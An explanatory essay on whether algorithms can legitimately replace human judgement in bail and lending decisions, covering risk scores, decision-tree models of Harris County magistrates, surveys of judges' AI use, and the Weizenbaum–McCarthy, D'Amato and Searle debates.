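# Whether algorithms can legitimately replace human judgement in judicial and financial decisions

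## What replacing human judgement means in a court and at a lender

A magistrate decides whether someone waits for trial at home or in jail, and a bank decides whether someone gets a loan and at what price. Courts and lenders began using statistical scores in the twentieth century to help people make these decisions. Some algorithms now approve or refuse credit without anyone reading the application, and language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can draft a court ruling complete with reasons. Whether an algorithm can legitimately make such decisions in a person's place is a question for moral and legal philosophy as much as for engineering.

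According to the computational argument, a judge's brain computes a ruling from the facts, so nothing is lost when an algorithm takes the judge's place. Opponents reply that a good decision needs more than the right output. They point to moral responsibility, fair procedure, and the role a person's reasons play in deciding.

An *algorithm* here is an explicit procedure, run by a machine, that turns the data of a case into a score, a decision or a draft decision. *Judgement* is everything a person does to settle a case: finding the facts, weighing considerations, deciding, and standing behind the decision. The work of a court requires this wide definition. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) sort a judge's tasks with a common teaching scheme (identify the issue, find the rule, apply it, conclude) and observe that it has no step for establishing the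 facts, although this takes up a good part of any trial. A court must also deliver a judgment even where the law has a gap or the evidence is thin, and rules on the burden of proof determine who loses when nobody can show what happened.

### A bail decision

If police in Houston, Texas, arrest a 22-year-old man for misdemeanour theft while an earlier theft charge against him is pending, a magistrate decides the terms of his release. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in Harris County, which includes Houston. The county used to follow a rigid schedule that tied release to the ability to pay. A court-supervised settlement in 2019 ended that and gave magistrates more discretion over the comparatively serious misdemeanours. In those cases a magistrate, whom the county hires to make the initial decision under its elected judges, hears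 the prosecutor and a public defender, then chooses between a personal bond and a secured bond. A personal bond lets the man go home, perhaps under supervision. A secured bond keeps him in jail until he pays a sum of money or finds someone to guarantee it. The county holds tens of thousands of these hearings a year. Magistrates granted a personal bond in 17.5% of the 22,361 cases that Manchanda and colleagues analysed.

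The magistrate needs a *prediction* of what the man will do if he goes home. Courts in several American states get help with this from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool for people awaiting trial. *Public Safety Assessment* (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, 2020), a short guide to the tool, lists nine factors, including age at arrest, earlier convictions and earlier failures to appear in court. The PSA uses these to predict whether the person will miss court, be arrested again, or be arrested again for violence. It gives one *risk score* for missing court and another for new arrest, each an estimate of probability on a scale of 1 to 6, and in some cases adds a warning flag for violence. Suppose the man scores 4 for missing court and 5 for new arrest, with no flag.

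Somebody has to choose the *threshold*, the risk score above which the decision goes against the person, because a score of 4 or 5 does not by itself determine what to do. With the PSA, a local policy team makes most of that choice in advance by drawing up a grid that pairs scores with conditions of release. In its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research asks these teams to fit the grid to statute, local policy and available resources. Two counties can therefore treat the same score differently without either being wrong. The law limits the choice. In California, release has to be the norm, and a judge may impose only the least restrictive conditions that will bring the person back to court and keep them within the law, according to *Public Safety Assessment*, a leaflet on Fresno County's website.

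The magistrate also judges how well the general rule fits this man. His record shows that he missed a court date last year, but the public defender explains that the court posted the notice to an address he had already left. The PSA still counts the missed date. A magistrate can also give a fact a meaning that it does not have in a points table. Manchanda and colleagues noticed that some magistrates granted personal bonds to people with felony charges pending because they reasoned that the open case would ensure punishment if those people offended again. In the PSA, a pending charge counts towards all three bad outcomes. These two approaches favour opposite decisions, though they do not strictly contradict each other, since the PSA estimates a risk and the magistrates considered what was already in place to deal with it.

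The defender's explanation about the address is part of the *hearing*, the man's chance to have his side heard before the magistrate rules. The magistrate sets a secured bond of $1,500 and gives the missed date and the second arrest as *reasons*. The magistrate may have decided on those grounds or on something else, such as the man's manner in the room. The consideration that actually determines a decision is the *operative reason*, and it can differ from the reasons recorded.

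The man does not have $1,500, so for now he stays in jail. The order binds the jailer because the magistrate's office carries the power to issue it, which the prosecutor lacks. That power is the magistrate's *authority*. *Responsibility* is the separate question of who must answer for the result if the man sits in a cell for three weeks over a misdirected letter, or if he goes free and robs someone. In *review*, a judge looks at the decision again and can change it.

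### A loan application

In another invented example, a woman applies online for $12,000 to replace her car. The lender's software pulls her credit history, adds the income, rent and length of employment she entered, and estimates a 9% probability that she will default. The lender refuses every applicant above 8%. She receives the refusal in under a minute, and no employee has opened her file.

A lender's decision depends almost entirely on a prediction of whether the applicant will repay. The prediction is compared with a threshold that managers set months ago for all applicants, with profits and losses in mind. This leaves little room to consider individual circumstances. An applicant who took a better-paid job six weeks ago after eleven years with one employer can enter her time in the current job on the form, but not the eleven years. The form is her only chance to make her case. When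 she is refused, American law requires the lender to tell her the main reasons, and its letter lists short employment and high card balances. The lender's software picked these from the inputs that lowered her score, without anyone deliberating over them.

The magistrate uses the state's power over a man who cannot take his case elsewhere, whereas the lender is deciding whether to lend its own money, within the laws against discrimination, and the woman can apply to another bank. That freedom helps her less if the other banks use the same score. The company is responsible for the refusal, since no loan officer turned her down. If she calls and a credit officer reopens her file, she gets *human review*, in which a person examines an algorithm's decision and has the power to change it. European data protection law gives people in her position some right to this review, but elsewhere it often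 depends on the lender's policy.

### Three kinds of algorithm

The PSA is a points table that converts a handful of facts from the record into a few small numbers. According to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, its designers at a philanthropic foundation used roughly 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions to look for facts associated with missed court dates and new arrests. In *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the Laura and John Arnold Foundation explained that each factor earns points according to the strength of its link with the outcome, and that race, ethnicity and geography are not used. A clerk can add up the points on paper, and anyone who doubts a score can recalculate it.

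A trained predictive model takes in the same sort of record, often with many more fields, and outputs a probability or a category. A training program searches for the rule that best reproduces the results of past cases, so nobody assigns points by hand. The simplest result is a decision tree, a branching series of questions (is another case pending? is the defendant under 25?) with a prediction at the end of each branch. A person can read a small tree at a glance. Lenders and others also use models that combine hundreds of trees, or neural networks with very many adjustable numbers, whose rules no one can follow by eye.

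Such a model predicts the kind of result it was trained on. The lender's model learned from whether past borrowers repaid, so it predicts whether new borrowers will repay. Manchanda and colleagues trained decision trees on the past rulings of individual magistrates, so their trees predict how those magistrates would rule. Such a tree may match a magistrate's rulings almost perfectly and still give no information about which defendants will turn up in court.

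A user can give a language model the charge sheet, the statements and the relevant statutes, and ask for a summary, a recommendation or a full draft judgment. The model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, using patterns from its training and whatever the user supplied. Its output can therefore have the outward form of a reasoned decision, which a score lacks. A magistrate given a score of 5 still has to work out what to do with it, but could simply sign a draft order.

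### Assistance and replacement

An algorithm *replaces* human judgement when its output takes effect without a person deciding the case, and *assists* it when a person decides with the algorithm's help. The difference has little to do with how advanced the algorithm is. A points table replaces a loan officer if the lender acts on the total automatically, while even the most capable language model only assists a judge who uses it to find precedents.

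On this definition, the woman's refusal was replacement, even though she could ask for review afterwards, because it took effect before anyone looked. The managers who chose 8% decided on a policy, not on her case. The man's bail order was assistance. *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, an explainer on the California courts' website, says that a judge considers other information besides the score and always makes the final decision.

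The hard cases lie between full automation and real human judgement. Suppose a magistrate has ninety files to clear in a morning and signs whatever the decision grid recommends. The magistrate has full power to decide otherwise, and the paperwork records a human decision, but it is hard to maintain that a person decided a case the magistrate has not considered. Official descriptions of a system usually state who has the last word, which is easy to establish. Whether that person uses this power depends on their workload and habits, and a written rule cannot guarantee it.

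### Legitimate, accurate, lawful, accepted

*Legitimacy* is a decision-maker's moral right to decide and to have the decision stand. People often confuse it with three other things.

Legitimacy is distinct from both accuracy and legality. A magistrate who misjudges the risk has still made an order that the jailer must follow until someone overturns it, while a neighbour with a flawless record of predicting crime may not lock anybody up. Better forecasts may be a good reason to give a decision-maker power, but they do not confer it. If a legislature passed a statute that let software set bail, the software's orders would be lawful, but people could still ask whether the legislature was entitled to hand over that power.

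*Perceived legitimacy* is how fair and acceptable people consider a decision or decision-maker to be. Researchers measure it with surveys and experiments. It matters in practice because courts depend on people complying, but people's trust in a court may not match how honest the court is.

Linna and Linna list some working requirements of a legitimate legal system: impartiality, predictable outcomes, reasoning that the parties can understand, and steps that the court can justify and an appeal court can check. Most of these concern how a court reaches its result, so a correct result does not show that the court has met them. A private lender has fewer requirements to meet. Many people think a bank owes an applicant an honest explanation, but few think it owes her a public trial.

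### How far replacement has gone by late 2026

Lenders routinely replace human judgement with algorithms. Card companies and online lenders automatically approve or refuse ordinary consumer applications, such as the woman's, which was refused within a minute. Their staff handle large loans, unusual applications and complaints.

Courts mostly use algorithms as aids. The best evidence for the United States is *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey sent in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 federal judges. Of the 112 who answered, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Two judges ticked "make decisions" and five ticked "inform decisions".

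The judges' survey answers only weakly support the conclusion Thomsen (2026) drew in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, a Bloomberg news report, that the vast majority of judges keep AI away from their rulings. Judges ticked the uses they recognised, so an unticked box does not mean they denied that use. Research also feeds into rulings, even if it is listed as a separate use. Some answers were inconsistent, as fifteen of the judges who ticked "I don't use AI in my work" had reported using one of the listed tools a few questions earlier. The questionnaire also did not define "make decisions", so the two judges who chose it may have meant something minor. Barely a fifth of the sample replied, including only six appeal judges, so the percentages are rough. Even so, they show little sign that AI was replacing human judgement in federal courts at the end of 2025.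 One judge's answer suggests a reason for the caution. A law clerk, out of curiosity, had asked an AI tool for a memo on a question she had just researched, and ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake.

The Association of European Administrative Judges, whose members hear disputes between citizens and public authorities, declared in its *Ljubljana Statement on AI* (May 2025) that AI "shall never replace human judges", though it may assist them. The association warns that a wait-and-see attitude will lead to "shadow AI", the uncontrolled use of whatever tools are available, and it wants judges involved from the start in building systems for courts. It is a professional body speaking about its own members' work, and its short statement gives little argument for the ban. The ban also fits awkwardly with the association's position that judges who use officially supplied tools cannot be liable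 for the tools' deficiencies. Judges would still make the decisions but would not answer for faults in the software, and the association does not name anyone who would.

Abu Dhabi has gone further than most. In July 2026 its Judicial Department announced an "AI Judicial Platform" that would cover the full judicial workflow and be rolled out over 18 months. According to the state news agency's text, which Aletihad carried, the platform would operate under "full human supervision and validation". The first phase went live on 28 September. According to Aletihad's *"قضاء أبوظبي" تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية* (2026), it gives prosecutors and criminal courts a "Judicial Assistant" that analyses certain types of case, recommends a decision and drafts the judgment, citing statutes and earlier rulings. The judge or prosecutor makes the final decision and is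 not bound by the recommendation. The system is formally an assistant, but it is involved in almost every step that a judge would otherwise take alone. The department has not yet published figures on how often judges depart from the draft. Outside the courts, one American arbitration body already offers an AI arbitrator to parties who agree to it.

The same department had already replaced human judgement in simpler matters before the platform existed. Its undersecretary, Yousef Saeed Al Abri, described the practice in June 2026 in Emirates 24|7's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department reviews AI initiatives to advance judicial, notary services* (2026). Once a person pays a fine, the system issues the order that lifts the travel ban or cancels the arrest warrant, "without human intervention". The order requires no forecast and hardly any weighing, because it depends on whether the money has arrived,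 and the person concerned is glad to have it quickly. But Al Abri said the department has also automated requests to open enforcement files in tenancy disputes, where enforcement means that someone has to pay or move out.

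## The argument that human choices are themselves computation

The computational argument starts from the claim that people who make judicial and financial decisions are already computing. It therefore extends beyond simple cases, such as lifting a travel ban after checking that someone has paid a fine, to much harder ones, such as bail rulings and prison sentences. Computer scientists were arguing over this claim and its implications half a century ago.

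### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that kept up a typed conversation by spotting keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it (Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). He wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) partly because of that alarm.

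In the book, Weizenbaum calls it "a monstrous obscenity" even to ask what judges and psychiatrists know "that we cannot tell a computer". The philosopher James Moor reproduces the passage in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979). Later accounts often attribute the question to John McCarthy, who ran Stanford University's AI laboratory. But Weizenbaum names nobody in the passage, and neither man mentions judges in their April 1976 replies to each other. McCarthy's general outlook would certainly have led him to answer "nothing". Spectrum Computing's *Idle Worship* repeats Weizenbaum's quotation of him as saying, in effect, that only the lack of a powerful enough logical calculus had kept researchers from formalising every aspect of the real world.

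Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, repeated from his book that he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle reach. He argued, however, that a computer learns about the world through experiences unlike a person's, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs, however great it becomes. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, countered that people who can neither see nor hear develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. This example shows that a difference in experience does not by itself prevent understanding. But a deaf and blind person has a human body, grows up among other people and can be hungry or afraid, so the example leaves open whether understanding could develop without any of these.

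The two also disagreed about what it means to do a job properly. Weizenbaum opposed psychotherapy by computer even if it "cured" people, and pointed out that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders while doing terrible harm. McCarthy replied that lobotomy does not cure anyone, because it destroys essential parts of the personality. A similar reply can be made about courts. If a critic objects that a computer would ignore what prison does to a defendant's children, a defender can agree that a good ruling considers the children, make that part of the task, and ask again whether a computer could do it. The reply is less effective when the objection is to a machine being involved at all. Weizenbaum feared that patients treated by a computer would come to regard themselves as mere objects. McCarthy could have counted that as a harmful side effect and tested for it, but a better program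 would not obviously remove it.

Weizenbaum also distinguished deciding from choosing. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he regarded deciding as a computational activity that people can ultimately program, and choosing as the product of judgement, which includes emotions and can compare unlike things without first converting them to numbers. A magistrate who weighs three weeks in a cell against the chance of another theft is choosing in this sense, because the two have no common unit.

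The distinction captures something about how such a decision feels, but it does not show that choosing is anything other than computation. People are often unaware of how they reach decisions. Moor gives the example of a driver who makes a string of complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. If people can compute without noticing it, we can infer little about what a magistrate's brain is doing from the fact that the magistrate is not aware of doing sums.

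Weizenbaum's most important claim does not depend on the distinction. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes him as granting that computers can make judicial decisions, and may sometimes make correct ones, but saying that nobody ought to give them the task because they would always decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He added that since we do not now know how to make computers wise, we ought not now to give them work that requires wisdom. The objection about wisdom would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer, but the objection about unacceptable bases is meant to be permanent, and Weizenbaum did much less to support it.

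In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976) reconstructs the book's argument. In his reconstruction, Weizenbaum holds that treating people as less than whole persons is wrong, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because language cannot capture all of human experience. Weizenbaum concludes that it is wrong to put computers in charge of matters that require understanding and empathy. Buchanan's best objection is that we sometimes want institutions to treat people as anonymous units rather than whole persons, as in voting. The same is true of much that happens in court, where a judge is supposed to disregard a litigant's wealth and family name.

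### The argument step by step

The argument from "a judge knows nothing that we could not tell a computer" to "a computer may replace the judge" needs something like the following steps.

1. A judge's choice results from a process in the judge's brain.
2. That process is a computation, which turns information about the case into a ruling.
3. A suitable machine could carry out any computation that a brain carries out.
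4. So a machine could make the judge's choice.
5. If a machine can make the same choice, nothing of moral importance is lost by letting it do so.
6. So replacing the judge with a machine raises no special objection.

Steps 1 to 4 are about ability, and only step 5, which Weizenbaum rejected, makes a moral claim. McCarthy mostly defended the claims about ability and was cautious about applying them. He wrote that he knew of no computer psychotherapist he would support, and that work on one was premature until researchers understood mental processes better.

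### D'Amato's determinable law

In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, Anthony D'Amato (1977), a law professor at Northwestern University, considered what would follow if computers could decide cases. He assumed that legal theorists had made the law completely determinable, so that a known procedure gives the answer to even the hardest case. A computer follows the procedure and has no discretion. A jury still finds the facts, an operator types them in, and the computer returns a number. The plaintiff wins if the number is positive and the defendant wins if it is negative. A number close to zero means that existing law barely favours the winner.

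D'Amato then asked what we would miss about the judge's "judgment", and whether the word might be a polite name for arbitrariness or bias. A judge might, for example, unconsciously favour deferential litigants. This is a human element in the decision, but nobody would want to program it into a replacement.

His sketch of the machine uses multiple regression, a standard statistical method. Researchers go through past cases, record the facts of each (1 if a fact is present, 0 if it is absent) and mark the result as +1 or −1. The program then looks for the set of weights that brings the calculated scores as close as possible to the actual results, by minimising the sum of the squared differences. With fifty recorded facts, the score of a new case is

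score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅₀x₅₀

where each x is a fact and each b its weight. D'Amato's main example is a dispute over which state's law governs an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting value b₀ is −0.2, that the program adds 0.9 if everyone involved lives in the state where the court sits, and that it subtracts 0.4 if the accident happened elsewhere. Two local residents who crashed in another state would score 0.3, and the court would apply its own state's law.

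This machine differs from the one in the thought experiment. D'Amato began by assuming that the law itself settles every case, but regression weights summarise what past judges did, including their mistakes. He knew that the method was different, and contrasted his inductive approach with TAXMAN, a program of the time that deduced its answers from part of the American tax code. But he did not mention that changing the method had also replaced a machine that applies the law with one that imitates judges.

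In a case D'Amato himself uses, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin abandoned its long-held rule that the law of the place of injury decides injury claims. The passenger had been hurt in Nebraska, whose law would probably have barred the claim, and the court thought that result contrary to Wisconsin's public policy. A program fitted to the earlier cases would have followed the old rule. D'Amato suggested adding a second, advisory score for public policy and leaving the final decision to a reviewing court.

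Human judgement is also needed before the program runs. D'Amato wanted trained lawyers to read every opinion in full and pick out the facts that had mattered to the court. If they included irrelevant facts, the program might correlate winning with the number of letters in a party's name.

Although he had assumed a great deal, his conclusions were modest. He proposed starting with procedural questions, where litigation is expensive and a wrong answer does little damage, and having a higher court re-examine any score between −0.05 and 0.05. He thought criminal trials would be the worst place to begin, because an American jury can acquit someone in defiance of the law, and a computer that has to follow the law could not provide that safeguard. He also expected precedents to stop evolving, and he thought Weizenbaum might be right that a machine without empathy would sometimes reach bizarre results.

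D'Amato disagreed with Weizenbaum mostly about cost. He argued that few people could afford a psychotherapist, so for most of them the alternative to a computer was no therapy at all. He admitted that this point does not apply to courts, where the parties do not pay for the judge. So even if steps 1 to 4 are granted, D'Amato still had to weigh the benefits and drawbacks in each area of law before he could say where a computer *should* decide.

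### Three meanings of "computational"

Someone who calls a judge's choice computational may mean that the brain computes, that a formula predicts the choice, or that a machine could produce the same output. People easily switch between these claims, as D'Amato did, but each supports a different conclusion.

If the brain computes, a ruling results from signals that pass between cells and combine in regular ways, with nothing outside the physical mechanism contributing. That would defeat the objection that no machine can judge because people are more than machines, but we would still learn very little about any particular algorithm. A spreadsheet and a chess program both compute, yet nobody would use one in place of the other. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors, which is surely not what a magistrate's brain does during a bail hearing.

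To claim that a formula predicts a choice is to claim that the choice follows a pattern visible from outside. The decision trees that Manchanda and colleagues fitted to bail rulings in Harris County are evidence of this kind. Such evidence does not show that the judge is computing, because a process can be predictable without being a computation. Astronomers predict an eclipse by solving equations, though the moon solves none. Some computations are also designed to be unpredictable, such as a program that generates random-looking numbers for encryption. Predicting a ruling is also different from making one, since a court clerk who always guessed the judge's decision correctly would not thereby release or jail anyone.

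The claim about outputs matters most for replacement. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result, and a user who only wants the list sorted has no reason to care which one ran. When people need only the output, a machine that reliably gives the same output is a good substitute, whether or not it works like a brain. A lender's estimate of the chance of default is close to such a case. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh similarly proposes testing an AI judge by how persuasive its written opinions are, rather than by how it produces them.

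"The same output" has to mean the same output in future cases, which is hard to establish. D'Amato's fifty yes-or-no facts can combine in 2⁵⁰ ways, more than a quadrillion, and no court's records contain more than a tiny fraction of them. Two procedures could agree on every recorded case and differ on the next one, as the old rule and the Wisconsin court did.

Moor thought a computer's competence should be determined by experiment, but the standards for judging its output are clear for some decisions and fuzzy for others. Anyone can check whether a bettor's horses win, so a bettor with a long winning record does not have to explain the choices. When standards are fuzzy, even experts disagree about which decisions were correct, so an assessor also needs to look at the justifications. Moor's example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that used more than 200 rules to recommend antibiotics and could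 explain its advice. In a preliminary test, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

A bail decision involves both kinds of standard. Whether the man in Houston turns up for his next hearing is a plain fact, but competent magistrates may disagree about whether it was right to keep him in jail because he did not have $1,500. A machine that matched one of those magistrates perfectly would reproduce that magistrate's answer without showing that it was right.

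### The computational theory of mind and its critics

The computational theory of mind, which Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor worked out from the 1960s onwards, develops the claim that the brain computes. It holds that thinking consists in processing internal representations by rules that respond only to their form. A pocket calculator does something similar when it adds 7 and 5, regardless of what someone is counting. Later versions of the theory replace explicit symbols with networks of simple connected units. The theory explains how a physical object can reason, since well-designed rules about form can lead from true statements to other true statements. It also allows the same mental process to run in different materials, as step 3 requires.

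Defenders sometimes try to establish step 3 with less argument by deriving it from the Church–Turing thesis. The Canadian law professor J.C. Smith thought they relied on it. In *Machine Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (1998), he takes the thesis to mean that human and machine intelligence are essentially equivalent, and doubts it for that reason. The thesis is much narrower. In the version Moor uses, if an algorithm can compute a function, then so can a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. This leaves open whether brains follow algorithms. Many scientists think a computer could in principle reproduce everything relevant that happens in a brain, and they may well be right, but that is a hypothesis about nature and does not follow from the thesis.

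J.C. Smith argued that D'Amato's question arises only for people who make two mistakes. One, which he traced to Descartes, is the belief that intelligence can exist without a body. The other, which he traced to Leibniz, is the belief that we could express all human thought in a universal language and settle disputes by calculation. To show that the body matters, he cited the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who described patients with damage to the emotional part of the brain. They could work out the best plan of action but failed to act on it. These cases are good evidence that emotion is part of how people decide, but they do not show that emotion is something other than computation. A program that issues rulings also does not need to be moved to act in the way a patient does. J.C. Smith also observed that no computer could use language as well as a two-year-old. That was fair in 1998, but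 language models now write fluent draft judgments.

A related objection is that nobody can write down what an expert knows. Kun (2026), reviewing a book by the computer scientist Benjamin Recht in *irrational decision book review*, reports a strong version, that scientific thinking cannot even explain how experts decide under stress, let alone automate it. This would have been a serious difficulty in 1976, when programmers had to *tell* a computer what to do, as the question about the judge assumes. The objection is weaker now because a training program can extract a pattern from thousands of past decisions even if the people who made them could never have stated it. The pattern may be just as hard to state, though, so the people who rely on the model may understand it no better than they understood the expert.

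The most famous objection is John Searle's, published in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with an English rule book for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle looks up the shapes and passes back answers so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he does not understand a word. He argued that a computer running a program does not understand either, because it too has only the shapes and the rules. A common reply is that Searle is one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do everything in his head, and he would still not understand Chinese. His critics respond that a system that understands Chinese could run inside a man who does not, and philosophers have not settled the matter.

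Searle conceded that brains are biological machines and that a machine can think. But he denied that running the right program is *sufficient* for thinking, just as a simulated storm does not make anyone wet. Evidence that judges are mechanisms therefore does not refute him. Neither does a machine that produces perfect rulings, since the Chinese room's answers were also perfect. A court would need to know whether it matters that its judge understands the case, or only that the ruling is right.

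In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning, the calculating that computers do extremely well, from judgement, which he reserved for thought committed to getting things right about the world. Someone with judgement cares whether a record is true of the person it describes and will reject it if it is not. A points table counts a missed court date on file even if the letter about it never arrived. Cantwell Smith did not rule out machines having judgement, but he thought the existing ways of building AI were not leading there. His standard is demanding for people too, since a magistrate who signs ninety orders in a morning without reading the files would not meet it.

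Critics who draw on Kant and Hannah Arendt argue that a calculation has no meaning until somebody's judgement supplies one. When the lender's software outputs 0.09, this is a 9% chance of default only because people decided what counts as a default, which past loans to learn from and what the number is for. Moor, who was friendly to decisions by computer, accepted part of this argument. He noted that for a machine to do even simple arithmetic, we have to interpret its activity as symbols. D'Amato's lawyers illustrate the same dependence when they read old opinions to decide which facts to enter. These critics conclude that calculation could never take the place of judgement.

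This convincingly describes where the judgement goes, but it is less effective as an objection to replacement. The people who defined default and chose the data judged loans in general, and none of them considered the application of the woman who wanted to replace her car.

### From "can" to "may"

Even if all these critics are wrong and steps 1 to 4 hold, the defender has shown only that *some* possible machine could make a judge's choices. A court or bank considering a particular product needs evidence that this product does the relevant work, and the claim that everything a judge does is computation does not provide it.

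Step 5 raises a different kind of problem because it infers a permission from a fact. *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (Kuipers, 1976), a note that Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, sent to McCarthy, draws this lesson from the book. It warns that people who think value judgements trivial may come to believe that conclusions about what to do follow directly from descriptive data. Moor illustrated the gap between fact and permission by distinguishing the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may be able to make an American president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution.

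The premise that human choices are computation does not show that a machine has the right to decide a case, because the premise applies to everyone. If it is true, an honest judge, a bribed judge and a passer-by all compute their choices, yet only the honest judge ought to decide the case, so computing cannot be what gives the honest judge that right. Computing also does not by itself disqualify a machine, since the honest judge computes too.

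Moor's own premise would close the gap. He thought we should let computers decide whenever that better serves our goals and values, and that people should keep only the choice of those basic goals. He was even willing to forbid people to override computer-driven cars if the cars saved many lives and accidents rose sharply whenever people intervened. Anyone who accepts this premise can argue for replacing judges wherever computers get better results. But that argument depends on the results, and would be just as strong if human brains did not compute. Moor himself set aside the idea that people are computers before he began his argument.

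The computational premise is most useful as a defence against critics who rely on a vague sense that people are special. McCarthy (1976) complained in a draft review of Weizenbaum's book that Weizenbaum seemed to object to analysing a living thing as a set of interacting parts, which taken literally would rule out medicine. Weizenbaum could be impatient with requests for argument. Buchanan objected to a passage in which Weizenbaum suggested that the duty not to treat everything as an object was reason enough to stop some research, and need not even be stated. If judges are mechanisms and we still want them to decide, a defender can fairly ask the critic to name the property that makes the difference and show that human judges have it.

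Many of the qualities usually said to separate human judges from machines do badly on this test. Some judges have little empathy, but litigants do not get a new trial because of it. Kuipers suggested shared culture. He wrote that social scientists could say a great deal about how much culture a judge needs to share with the people in court, and that a computer would fall short, which made the objection to a computer judge technical rather than moral. This claim is testable, and the answer may change. Language models have learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, while a judge and a defendant from the same city may have very little in common. The contrast between judging and calculating also fails to separate people from machines. Weizenbaum took it from Arendt, and Berry notes that the calculators she had in mind were human policy-makers, whose confident reasoning she blamed for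 failures in Vietnam.

A defender of algorithms who asks critics to prove that judges have the property in question must also be ready to show that the algorithm has it or that the decision doesn't require it. The property may lie outside the decision-maker's head. Voters can remove an elected judge from office, and a judge who accepts a bribe can go to prison. A critic who thinks this accountability is what matters can agree that every judge's brain is a computer and still object to replacing judges with algorithms.

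## How closely judges and loan officers can be copied by formulas

A person's choices can be predictable whether or not the brain is a computer, so the claim that a formula predicts a judge's rulings needs its own evidence. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, suggested using linear models, formulas that add up weighted facts, to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind". The psychologist Robyn Dawes recounts this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) and reviews later work on clinicians, admissions committees and loan officers. The most detailed recent study of judges covers bail magistrates in Harris County.

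### Fitting a formula to a magistrate

To model a magistrate, researchers build a table with one row for each past hearing, which lists facts about the defendant and the charge and ends with the ruling. D'Amato's regression looked for weights to fit such a table. For a decision tree, the training program first turns every fact into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the defendant has had more than one warrant, and then looks for the tree with the lowest value of

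cost = share of rulings predicted wrongly + λ × number of endpoints

where an endpoint is the prediction at the end of a branch and λ is a small penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.001, an extra endpoint has to reduce the error by more than a tenth of a percentage point to be worth adding. A tree of depth five needs at most five answers to reach a prediction and has at most 32 endpoints.

A small tree for an invented magistrate with 400 past rulings might look like this:

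- No other case pending: predict a personal bond (correct in 70 of 100 rulings).
- Another case pending, with an earlier warrant: predict a secured bond (correct in 190 of 200).
- Another case pending, no earlier warrant, under 25: predict a personal bond (correct in 35 of 50).
- Another case pending, no earlier warrant, 25 or over: predict a secured bond (correct in 40 of 50).

The tree matches 335 of the 400 rulings, or 84%. It predicts a secured bond for the 22-year-old in Houston if his missed court date led to a warrant, and he did get a secured bond. It has no information about the letter that went to his old address.

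### The Harris County trees

Manchanda and colleagues began with 531,921 criminal cases from 2020 to early 2025. They kept the first bail ruling in cases that went to a hearing and dropped cases in which a magistrate had approved release on paper, so many of the easiest releases are missing. This and other filtering left 22,361 cases. They modelled 21 of the 24 magistrates because the other three had heard too few cases.

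The researchers fitted the trees in two rounds. In the first, they collected every tree that scored within 1% of the best one for each magistrate. The best trees matched between 61% and 99% of a magistrate's rulings. The researchers then removed every ruling that all of these trees for a magistrate got wrong. This removed about 18% of all cases, and between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's. In the second round, they fitted one new tree, of depth five or less, to each magistrate's remaining cases. These final trees matched between 75% and 100% of the remaining rulings, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

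Removing these cases inflates the final figures. They were removed because the good trees had failed on them, so a tree fitted to the rest was bound to do well. For Magistrate 4 (the study uses numbers instead of names), the match rose from 66% in the first round to 92% in the second, though some of that rise may be due to a lower penalty for complexity in the second round. A county that wanted to replace Magistrate 4 could not count on 92%, because new cases are not labelled as predictable or unpredictable, and an algorithm would have to rule on all of them.

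Manchanda and colleagues removed these cases because they wanted to learn which facts mattered to each magistrate. If a ruling depended on something missing from the data, the program might attribute it to the wrong fact. Removing the cases makes sense for comparing the influence of different facts, but is much less helpful for finding out how often a formula would agree with a magistrate.

Raw accuracy also overstates how well a formula copies the magistrates, because they granted so few personal bonds. Predicting a secured bond every time would be right 82.5% of the time, while the best first-round trees averaged only about 78% across the magistrates. This comparison slightly understates the trees' performance, because the program gave extra weight to mistakes about the rarer ruling, which tends to lower raw accuracy.

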